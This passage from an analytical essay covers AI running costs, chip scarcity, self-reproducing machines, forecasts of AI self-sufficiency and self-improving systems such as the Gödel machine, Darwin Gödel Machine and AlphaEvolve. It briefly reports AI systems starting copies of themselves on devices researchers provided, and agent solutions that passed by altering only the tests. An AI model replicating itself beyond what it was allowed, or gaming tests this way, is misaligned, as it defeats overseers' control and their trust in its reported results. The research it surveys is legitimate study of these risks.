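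Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for to get the benefit. But it gives reasons to doubt the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI's graphs have few points and no numbers on one axis. Training methods have also improved since then. These doubts about the exact factor are reasonable, but they don't change the main point that some new abilities cost more per use.

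### AI costs and human wages

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), compared the cost of AI agents with the wages of software engineers. He started from time horizons measured by the organisation METR. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. Over seven years, time horizons had grown from a few seconds to a few hours, but models had also become about 4,000 times larger and were writing about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Ord therefore suspected that much of the progress came from spending more.

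He used a METR graph that shows the time horizon each system reaches as its budget rises. Dividing the budget by the time horizon gives a cost per hour of human work. Each system has a "sweet spot" where this cost is lowest, and past it the budget has to rise faster than the time horizon. Ord put the cost of a human engineer at $120 an hour. He found:

- Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents an hour at their sweet spots, and OpenAI's o3 cost $40.
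- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour near the limit of its abilities.
- GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its longest.

Systems that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical uses of AI would fall increasingly far behind METR's headline figures. He compared the leading systems to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

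He acknowledged that the graph covered few systems and that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of the older and more expensive o1. His highest figures may therefore be several times too high.

The method also tends to overstate costs. The budget in the graph is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks take less. Suppose an agent usually spends $1 on a two-hour task, but needs up to $10 for the longer tasks that raise its time horizon to two hours. Ord's method gives $5 an hour, but the typical two-hour task costs 50 cents an hour. This undermines his comparison with human wages more than his general point that the last gains in ability are the most expensive.

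Ord compared only systems that were at the frontier when they came out, and Epoch AI's main reply is that the price of a given level of ability soon falls. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI accepts that the fall may slow, because very small models may never be good general agents and tests can overstate how capable cheap models are.

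Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because a new ability may be too expensive to use when it first appears and cheap a year or two later. The delay Grace expected between human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at the cost of a human worker may therefore be short.

The prices of 2026 models suggest that running costs are now well below an engineer's wage for much of this work. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens that Kimi K3 writes, $3 per million that it reads for the first time, and 30 cents per million that it has already read and kept notes on. An agent that works for an hour at 50 tokens per second writes 180,000 tokens. It also goes back over its earlier text at every step, which might add up to 16 million tokens of reading. If its notes cover 90% of that, which is about the share Moonshot reports for programming, the hour costs:

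| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 180,000 | $2.70 |
| New reading | 1.6 million | $4.80 |
| Repeated reading | 14.4 million | $4.32 |
| Total | | $11.82 |

This is a tenth of Ord's $120, though the agent may achieve more or less in an hour than a person would.

Failures add to the cost, because someone has to find them. If a failed task can simply be tried again, the cost of each success is:

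(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

Suppose it costs $12 to run an AI agent on a task that would take an engineer two hours, and the agent succeeds half the time. An engineer then spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, which costs $30. Each success takes two attempts on average, so it costs $84, compared with $240 for an engineer to do the whole task. Human checking accounts for $60 of the $84, so even a free agent would save only $24 per success, while one that always succeeded would save $42.

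On long tasks, reliability matters even more. If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task and has a time horizon of h hours, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is 2^(-t/h). Leaving out the cost of checking, let c be its cost per hour of human work and w the human wage. The agent is cheaper than a person as long as:

t < h × log2(w/c)

If the agent costs $12 and the person $120, the agent is cheaper on tasks up to 3.3 times its time horizon. Cutting its cost to $1.20 only doubles this, to 6.6 times. Doubling the time horizon would do just as much. (This assumes that every failure means starting again. Companies can do better by splitting a long task into parts and checking each one.)

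These figures don't show that a company could replace a whole employee for $12 an hour. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. Human-level AI would have to do better, which might take more tokens.

### Free to copy but too expensive to use

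Copying does not make a system cheaper to run. Suppose the first human-level system has to reason at such length that an hour of human work costs $1,000. Its developer could send the weights to a hundred data centres in an afternoon, but each copy would still cost $1,000 for every hour of human work it did. A few customers would pay that, for instance for an urgent answer that no available expert could give, but most would keep hiring people. The AI in AI Impacts' example, which costs ten billion dollars a year, could be just as easy to copy, but ten copies would cost a hundred billion dollars a year to run.

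A human-level system may also have to compete on price with average workers, who earn much less than software engineers. A system that costs $60 an hour would be half the price of an engineer at $120, but too expensive to replace an office worker at $30.

If running costs are low enough, the supply of hardware limits the number of copies instead. Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could start a separate copy of themselves on a device the researchers had given them. Someone still has to supply the device, which for a large model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

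Such machines are already hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how difficult it is to rent a large group of chips. In August, renting a B300 cost more than three times what a large owner spends to run one, which suggests that customers paid extra because chips were scarce.

Cheap human-level AI would make the shortage worse. If each of nine agents on a machine could do work worth $30 an hour, the machine would earn $270 an hour, about four times the August rent. Companies would compete for chips, and rents would rise. Until manufacturers could meet demand, the price of a running copy would depend on what its work was worth, and chip owners would get most of the gain.

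Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the fast memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using frontier models. An agent can work 168 hours a week, so if each did as much in an hour as a person, they would match roughly 140 million to 720 million people working 40 hours a week. With efficient open models, the number of agents could reach billions. According to Epoch AI, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the chips' computing power grew 2.6-fold. This implies that each unit of computing power can now run nearly twice as many agents as a year earlier.

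## Whether AI could reproduce the machines it runs on

Copying a model's weights takes minutes, but every copy needs a machine to run on, and people operate the mines, chip plants and building sites needed to produce those machines. If AI systems could do all of this work, their numbers could keep growing without people. Since the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers have studied whether a machine can reproduce itself.

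### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

According to one old argument, no machine can copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this. As Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain, his machine has four parts:

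- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates descriptions;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on in turn;
- a description of A, B and C, written f(A + B + C).

The machine reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new A, B and C.
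3. The constructor attaches the duplicate description to the new machine.

The machine therefore has to both carry out the description and copy it. If it only carried it out, the offspring would have no description and could not reproduce. Because the machine can copy the description without interpreting it, the description never has to describe itself. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways. Ribosomes and other parts of the cell carry out its instructions, and enzymes called polymerases copy it.

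Under the same scheme, a machine can build one more complex than itself, contrary to the objection that machines can only make simpler ones. If the description also covers an extra device D, the offspring is A + B + C + D.

Burks (1969), who edited von Neumann's unfinished work, writes in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* that von Neumann essentially worked out what logical organisation is enough for a machine to reproduce itself. But he adds that the physical version of the model is unsuitable for studying the physics or chemistry of reproduction. In that version, the machine floats on a lake among unlimited girders, switches and artificial muscles and picks out the ones it needs, so it does not have to mine anything or make any parts. Von Neumann also set aside the question of energy, and the basic scheme assumes that the parts work and the copier makes no mistakes. He may have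 meant to deal with unreliable parts in a later model, but he died in 1957 and left no known work on that model. Nobody has built the machine, which might have needed millions of parts.

Von Neumann recognised that self-reproduction becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The AI systems that Pan, Dai and colleagues tested did something similar when they started copies of themselves on a device that the researchers had provided.

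### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a small team in a NASA study designed a factory to reproduce itself on the Moon (report edited by Freitas and Gilbreath). The "seed" would weigh 100 tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could land. Robots would mine the lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts. The factory would be 120 metres across and draw about 1.7 megawatts from a roof of solar cells.

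The team assumed that the factory would take a year to make its own weight in new machinery, then estimated the equipment needed. After a year of setup, the number of factories would double every year, reaching 512 after ten working years. If the factories worked together and each new one joined in as soon as it was finished, there would be about 12,000. The difference comes only from how soon new machinery starts work.

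Freitas and Merkle report that an earlier NASA working group considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. The group calculated that ordinary factories would take 6,000 years and self-reproducing ones less than 20. NASA never funded the next stage, in which a computer-controlled robot would have assembled another robot and computer from ready-made modules.

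### The last few per cent of parts

A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable. The remaining parts include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call them "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people cannot make.

Closure is difficult because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, r new kinds of part. The total number of kinds is then the original number multiplied by:

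1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part needs 10,000 in total. If r is 1 or more, the number of kinds it needs grows without limit.

Raw materials present a similar problem. In the NASA study, a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Getting all of them took 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper for the factory to import the last 5% to 10% of its materials.

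Imports can stop exponential growth, however. Suppose that a 100-ton factory copies itself in a year with 96% closure, so each copy needs 4 tons of imported parts. This is 25 times less than shipping the whole factory. But if suppliers can deliver only 40 tons a year, there can be at most ten new factories a year:

| Years | Factories with unlimited imports | Factories with 40 tons of imports a year |
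|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 176 |

Measuring closure by weight also ignores cost. If ordinary machinery costs $20 per kilogram, the 96 tons that the factory makes for itself are worth $1.9 million. If the 4 tons it imports are computers at $3,000 per kilogram, roughly the price of a $400,000 AI server weighing 130 kilograms, they cost $12 million. The factory would then make 96% of itself by weight but only 14% by value.

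Adding a chip plant would remove the need to import chips but make the factory enormously larger. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. They also point out that full closure is certainly possible on a large enough scale, because all the factories in the United States together can make more factories. People run those factories, so the example shows that closure is possible for materials and parts but leaves open whether it is possible for labour.

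### Whether reproduction is simpler than intelligence

Freitas and Merkle argue that reproduction is fairly simple compared with intelligence. They estimate that matching a human mind takes 10^13 to 10^15 operations per second, while a sophisticated cell-repairing robot would need at most 10^9. The replicators they surveyed, including machines, software and living things, can each be described in 10^12 bits or fewer. They cite estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 bits for a human brain, based on one bit per synapse. They conclude that people could probably build general-purpose replicators long before AI.

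So far, AI systems have learned to do skilled programming work, but no factory reproduces itself from raw materials. The NASA team estimated that its lunar factory would take 2.7 × 10^11 bits to describe. That is 34 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of the size of Kimi K3's weights, so storing the instructions is not the obstacle. A short description is enough only if the surroundings supply the complicated parts, as they do for a computer virus, which can be a few kilobytes long because it runs on a computer that already exists.

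Freitas and Merkle are probably right that a machine need not be intelligent to reproduce, since bacteria reproduce without human-level minds. But the hardware that today's AI runs on is much harder to reproduce than a bacterium, which builds copies of itself from the chemicals around it.

### What it takes to make one AI chip

Globaia, which publishes an atlas of the physical supply chain behind AI, counts 109 stages with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The main steps are:

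1. Miners dig up quartz, rare earths and other minerals.
2. Refiners turn them into very pure silicon, special gases and light-sensitive chemicals, and wafer makers slice and polish the silicon.
3. Engineers design the circuits with specialised software, and mask makers produce the patterns for printing them.
4. A chip plant prints the patterns onto the wafers with lithography machines and uses other machines to etch and deposit layers of material.
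5. Memory makers produce the fast memory, and a packaging plant joins it to the processor.
6. Other companies supply the servers, networks, cooling, buildings and electricity.

Every step needs machines that have supply chains of their own. According to the essay *The Silicon Leash*, an advanced chip plant costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The most advanced lithography machines cost $180 million to $380 million each. Their maker, ASML, has more than 5,000 suppliers. Two of these, the German companies Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, make components that nobody else can, according to the report *The Machine Behind AI*. The report also warns that having three makers of the fast memory is no reassurance, because all three rely on the same packaging from TSMC.

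A self-reproducing AI system would therefore have to reproduce something close to the whole chip industry, along with the mines and power stations behind it. Nobody knows how small such a system could be. In 1982, Freitas and Gilbreath described the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy as unknown. A system designed to reproduce itself could use fewer materials and older, simpler chips, but it would then need more chips and more power to run the same AI.

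### How soon AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone, reached when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra, now at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

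One reason for the difference is tacit knowledge, know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

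They also disagree about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and he worries about batteries and repairs. Durability greatly affects what a robot costs per hour. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour has to work for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break, to earn back its price. If it wore out after a week of nonstop work, it would cost about $180 an hour.

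Lee's reporting on simpler robots supports his caution. Six years before the interview, he saw delivery robots from the company Starship carrying lunches around a university campus. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they are still not everywhere.

Lee also expects companies to stop short of full automation, because it is often cheaper to have a fixed robot do 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest than to build a robot that can do everything. That person has to be on site, such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but she knows of no detailed count. A count would be important because a fall in the number would be the most direct evidence that AI was getting closer to self-sufficiency.

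Lee argues persuasively that a company gains little by replacing its last few workers. AI could therefore become very good at physical work long before it could survive without people. That delay would matter a great deal in a forecast of whether AI could outlive humanity, but much less in one of how fast industry could grow.

### How fast robot-run industry could double

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, and can therefore operate robots, but that there is no other new technology. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.

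Von Neumann also worked out the mathematics for this problem. In an economy with one product that reinvests everything, each dollar of output has to cover the inputs it uses up (a), the replacement of worn-out equipment and the purchase of new equipment. If a dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of equipment, a share d of the equipment wears out each year, and the economy grows at rate g, then:

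1 = a + dk + gk, so g = (1 − a) ÷ k − d

With illustrative values of a = 0.5, k = 0.8 and d = 0.06, growth is 0.565 per year. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g, or 1.2 years. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries together. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he adds the likely obstacles one at a time, for factories that run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance:

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
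|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories can't run without workers, so people consume most of what they produce instead of building more factories. An automated economy could build the workers too.

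Other forecasters who assume full automation have reached similar figures, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers at first, before robots take over the work.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double from this starting point. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

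Energy is the most serious shortage in his model. Building enough machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, which gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that a reliable supply would need far more than four hours of storage, which would make solar power even more expensive.

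### The sceptical case

*A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024) replies to the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagined robot factories covering the Nevada desert. Robots would have to mine and transport the materials for those factories, and someone would first have to build the robots. Producing much more of any advanced product also requires producing more of all its components. The essay therefore concludes that a robot revolution would take decades at best.

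An industry can grow despite this circularity, as the steel industry did even though steel mills contain steel. Binder's estimate already includes the inputs that mining and transport need. The delays are harder to answer. His table assumes that equipment waits an average of one month before it is useful, and that buildings wait six months. If buildings waited two years, which corresponds to about four years of construction, and the only other thing slowing growth were the cost of robots and computers, output would double every 1.4 years. That is still very fast, but the economy would grow about sevenfold while a chip plant was under construction. Investors would need about six plants under construction for each one in operation, and would have to pay for them years before the customers existed.

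*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Chemists have made many of the components of living cells, but after seventy years nobody has assembled a living cell from ordinary chemicals, partly because reactions that work separately can spoil one another. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician, uses this as a warning about self-improving AI, but it applies at least as well to factories. The comparison is weaker for industry as a whole, because engineers already have a working industrial system and can replace its human workers one task at a time, whereas chemists have to get a cell working from scratch.

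Binder also replies to the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate, arguing that workers freed from the automated tasks could do the rest. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument works if the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks and live near the work, but not if those tasks include adjusting lithography machines, which few people know how to do.

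The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will be able to do all the physical work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That is fair, since Binder assumes full automation.

### What would make physical copying cheap

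For AI to reproduce its hardware cheaply, robots would have to last for months or years and repair one another. They would also have to make the expensive parts, especially chips, as well as the heavy ones. Investors and governments would have to approve and pay for the slowest stages years in advance. Even then, chips would stay expensive until supply caught up with demand.

A different technology might avoid the long supply chain. Cotra mentions tiny, partly biological machines that a superintelligent system might design. Freitas and Merkle describe a mechanical arm of about four million atoms, which nobody has built. It would place a million atoms per second, so it could handle its own mass in four seconds. With known technology, doubling the hardware would take about a year even on Binder's optimistic figures.

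## What an AI system can change in its own design

A model or factory that copies itself only makes more of the same thing. To get something better, somebody has to change the design. Chalmers treats this as a separate step in his argument and calls it the extension premise: if there is human-level AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. (By "soon" he means within decades.)

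### Methods that people can extend

Chalmers defends the premise as follows:

1. If people produce human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon have the capacity to extend it.
3. Extending it will yield AI more intelligent than any human.
4. So, absent defeaters, human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it makes more intelligent systems. Chalmers considers the second and third steps true by this definition, which leaves only the first to defend. But the third step also requires that the method can be extended many times, because if a system has only average human ability, one improvement may still leave it well below the cleverest people.

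Chalmers gives two methods, reproduction and brain emulation, that produce human-level minds without showing how to make better ones. Once an emulation reproduces a brain's behaviour accurately, more accuracy only makes it more like the same brain. Emulation could still help indirectly. Engineers could run the emulated brains faster, alter them, or study them to learn how thinking works, but they would then need another method to get beyond human intelligence.

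Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. He does not find it very plausible that humans are already as intelligent as a system can be, or that people's ability to create intelligence runs out at their own level, though a sceptic could argue either. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit were at the human level.

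The argument shows only that *people* could extend the method. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that being intelligent enough to do a task differs from being able to improve one's intelligence at it, and he quoted Chalmers's remark about machine learning as an example of confusing the two. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, though he calls the objection probably Walsh's strongest. His reply works for superintelligence but not for a system with only average human abilities.

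### Knowing the recipe without understanding the weights

Developers of today's models have the training recipe as code, data and settings, but they don't fully understand the weights it produces. They can still make better models, much as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Machine learning therefore passes Chalmers's test, but developers extend the method largely by trying things and keeping what works.

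A model does not automatically have access to its own training recipe. The weights file does not list the training data or settings, so someone who copies it gets the model without the instructions for making it. A system can work on its own recipe only if the developer gives it the code or it knows enough about AI research to write a recipe itself.

Even full access to its own code might not be enough for a system to improve its design. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that a system might become harder to understand as it improves, so one that could analyse itself completely at first might later lose that ability.

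This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would understand itself just because it could read its own files, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could improve itself. People have not redesigned their brains by trial and error partly because each trial would take about twenty years and be an experiment on a child. An engineer can train a small language model overnight and delete it in the morning. If trials are quick and easy enough, understanding matters less, so it helps to know what a trial requires for each part of an AI system.

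### What each kind of change costs to test

The table lists the parts of a system that an AI could change, starting with those that are quickest to test. The times are rough estimates.

| Part | What changes | How to test the change | Time for one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level code | The instructions that tell chips how to do the arithmetic | Run it, check the answer and time it | Seconds to minutes |
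| Scaffold | The tools, memory and instructions around the model | Give the system a set of tasks | Hours |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Train further, then give the model tests | Hours to weeks |
| Training recipe | Architecture, data, objective, optimiser and settings | Train small models, then larger ones | Hours for a small model, months for a full run |
| Chips | The circuits | Simulate them, then manufacture them | Days in simulation, a year or more for a finished chip |

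Low-level code is easy to test because engineers can check its output against a right answer and measure which version runs faster. Faster code makes training or inference cheaper but does not change how capable the model is.

An AI system can change its weights by writing new training examples or practising tasks, and then running a training program that calculates the adjustments. Nobody can improve the weights by reading them and correcting the wrong ones. For the example model described earlier, with 5 × 10^11 active parameters, training on 100 million more tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 210 chip-hours, or roughly $400. Practice by reinforcement learning costs more.

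Changing the recipe produces a new model and does not change the existing one. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 chip-hours and costs around $170, so a laboratory can try thousands of ideas at this size. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a full-sized test would cost $125 million, the same as the example run.

An AI system can already build and improve a language model on a small scale. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes giving an AI system a single prompt, as an ordinary user, asking it to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The system did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tested several, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that built it. Conitzer attributes this mainly to his limited computing power,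 and notes that AI companies have far more. The experiment shows that an AI can follow a known training method, which is easier than finding a better one.

It can be hard to tell whether a change to any part other than low-level code is an improvement. Yampolskiy observes that a change usually makes a system better at some things and worse at others, and asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement, and so far people have nearly always made that decision.

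### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious design for a self-improving program avoids trial and error altogether. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works like this:

1. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solver and a proof searcher.
2. It also has a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its surroundings, and the reward it is supposed to collect.
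3. While the problem-solver gets on with its work, the proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now leads to more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
4. When it finds one, the program makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The quantity to maximise is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

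Here r is the reward at each moment, T is the last moment and E is the average over possible outcomes, given what the machine knows. The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later by continuing to search. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting, so Schmidhuber can prove that each change is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

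Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time to search. By Löb's theorem, such a system also cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so it has difficulty proving that a successor which reasons by the same rules will always reason correctly.

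In practice, the main difficulty comes before the search for a proof, in writing the axioms. Suppose a programming agent considers giving itself a tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that whether this helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the tasks it will meet, and that a tool that suits one set-up may confuse an agent in another. To prove that the tool is useful, the machine would need axioms that describe the model's behaviour and the world's software projects, and nobody knows how to write those. As of 2026, AI systems are very good at finding proofs, but they can't prove that the tool is useful until someone can state that claim formally.

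Proving that a part works correctly is practical when engineers can say exactly what it should do. For example, they can prove that a simplified circuit gives the same output as the old one for every input.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a programming agent that rewrites its own scaffold, while the weights of the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stay fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The program then repeated these steps 80 times:

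1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model read the records of one of the parent's failures and proposed an improvement.
3. The parent made the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well.
5. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent was proportional to:

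1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working offspring)

The first part favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those the program has tried little. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and already has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves 20% and has none gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen. This allows the program to build on changes that help only later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

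The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source Python programs, and in a separate experiment from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. For Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
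| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always changes the newest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. In that version, the agents improved at the tasks but never made the further changes themselves. It still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full version, so at most about a third of the full version's gain came from agents getting better at modifying agents. The comparison somewhat favours the full version, which cost about $22,000 to run, compared with $10,000 for the other.

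The changes were sensible but ordinary. They let the agent view part of a file and replace a few lines, make several attempts and have a model choose the best, and try again if its solution had altered only the tests. About half of the new agents could no longer edit code properly and were discarded. The best one solved about as many tasks as the best open-source scaffold that people had designed for the same model, which solved 51% of them. So the changes let the model use ability that it already had but that poor tools had held back.

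Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The improvements carried over much less on Polyglot, where the score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Scores on small sets of tasks were also somewhat inflated. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used to select it but 30.7% on the full set.

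A run took about two weeks and cost $22,000, and each new agent took about eight hours. The same money would hire an engineer at $120 an hour for four and a half weeks, so the method was not obviously cheaper than a person even at this task. It should become cheaper as models improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training program and so change the model itself, but they did not try this because of the cost.

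### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, changes code that other programs use, including the code that trains its own underlying model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores the results. The best programs become the starting point for more changes.

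Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results for several parts of the company's computing:

- A better way of splitting up a large multiplication made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- A simplified arithmetic circuit passed the engineers' checks and went into the design of a coming Google AI chip.
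- Experts who had needed weeks to speed up a piece of low-level code could now do it with days of automated experiments.

Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the first result is a case of an AI system making its own successors faster to train. It also shows why a large improvement to one part can have a small effect on the whole. Code that is 23% faster takes 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, less time. If that saved 1% of the total training time, the code originally took up only about 5% of it. Even if the code had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

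A 1% saving on the example run is worth $1.25 million, which is worthwhile. But if training recipes become three times as efficient each year, ordinary progress saves the same amount in a little over three days.

AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose solutions a computer can score. People also have to supply a problem description and a starting program. The paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that the system's developers set up most of their mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, found that they spent many months working out which hidden constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. The difference may be due to how well people already understood the problem. If the search keeps exploiting a loophole in the scoring, someone has to notice and fix it.

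Google has since used AlphaEvolve much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the system's algorithms now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Google Cloud also offers the system to outside customers.

### Systems that change more of the process

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents. More recent systems let the agent rewrite some of these parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system from the same year that can modify its own procedure for making modifications.

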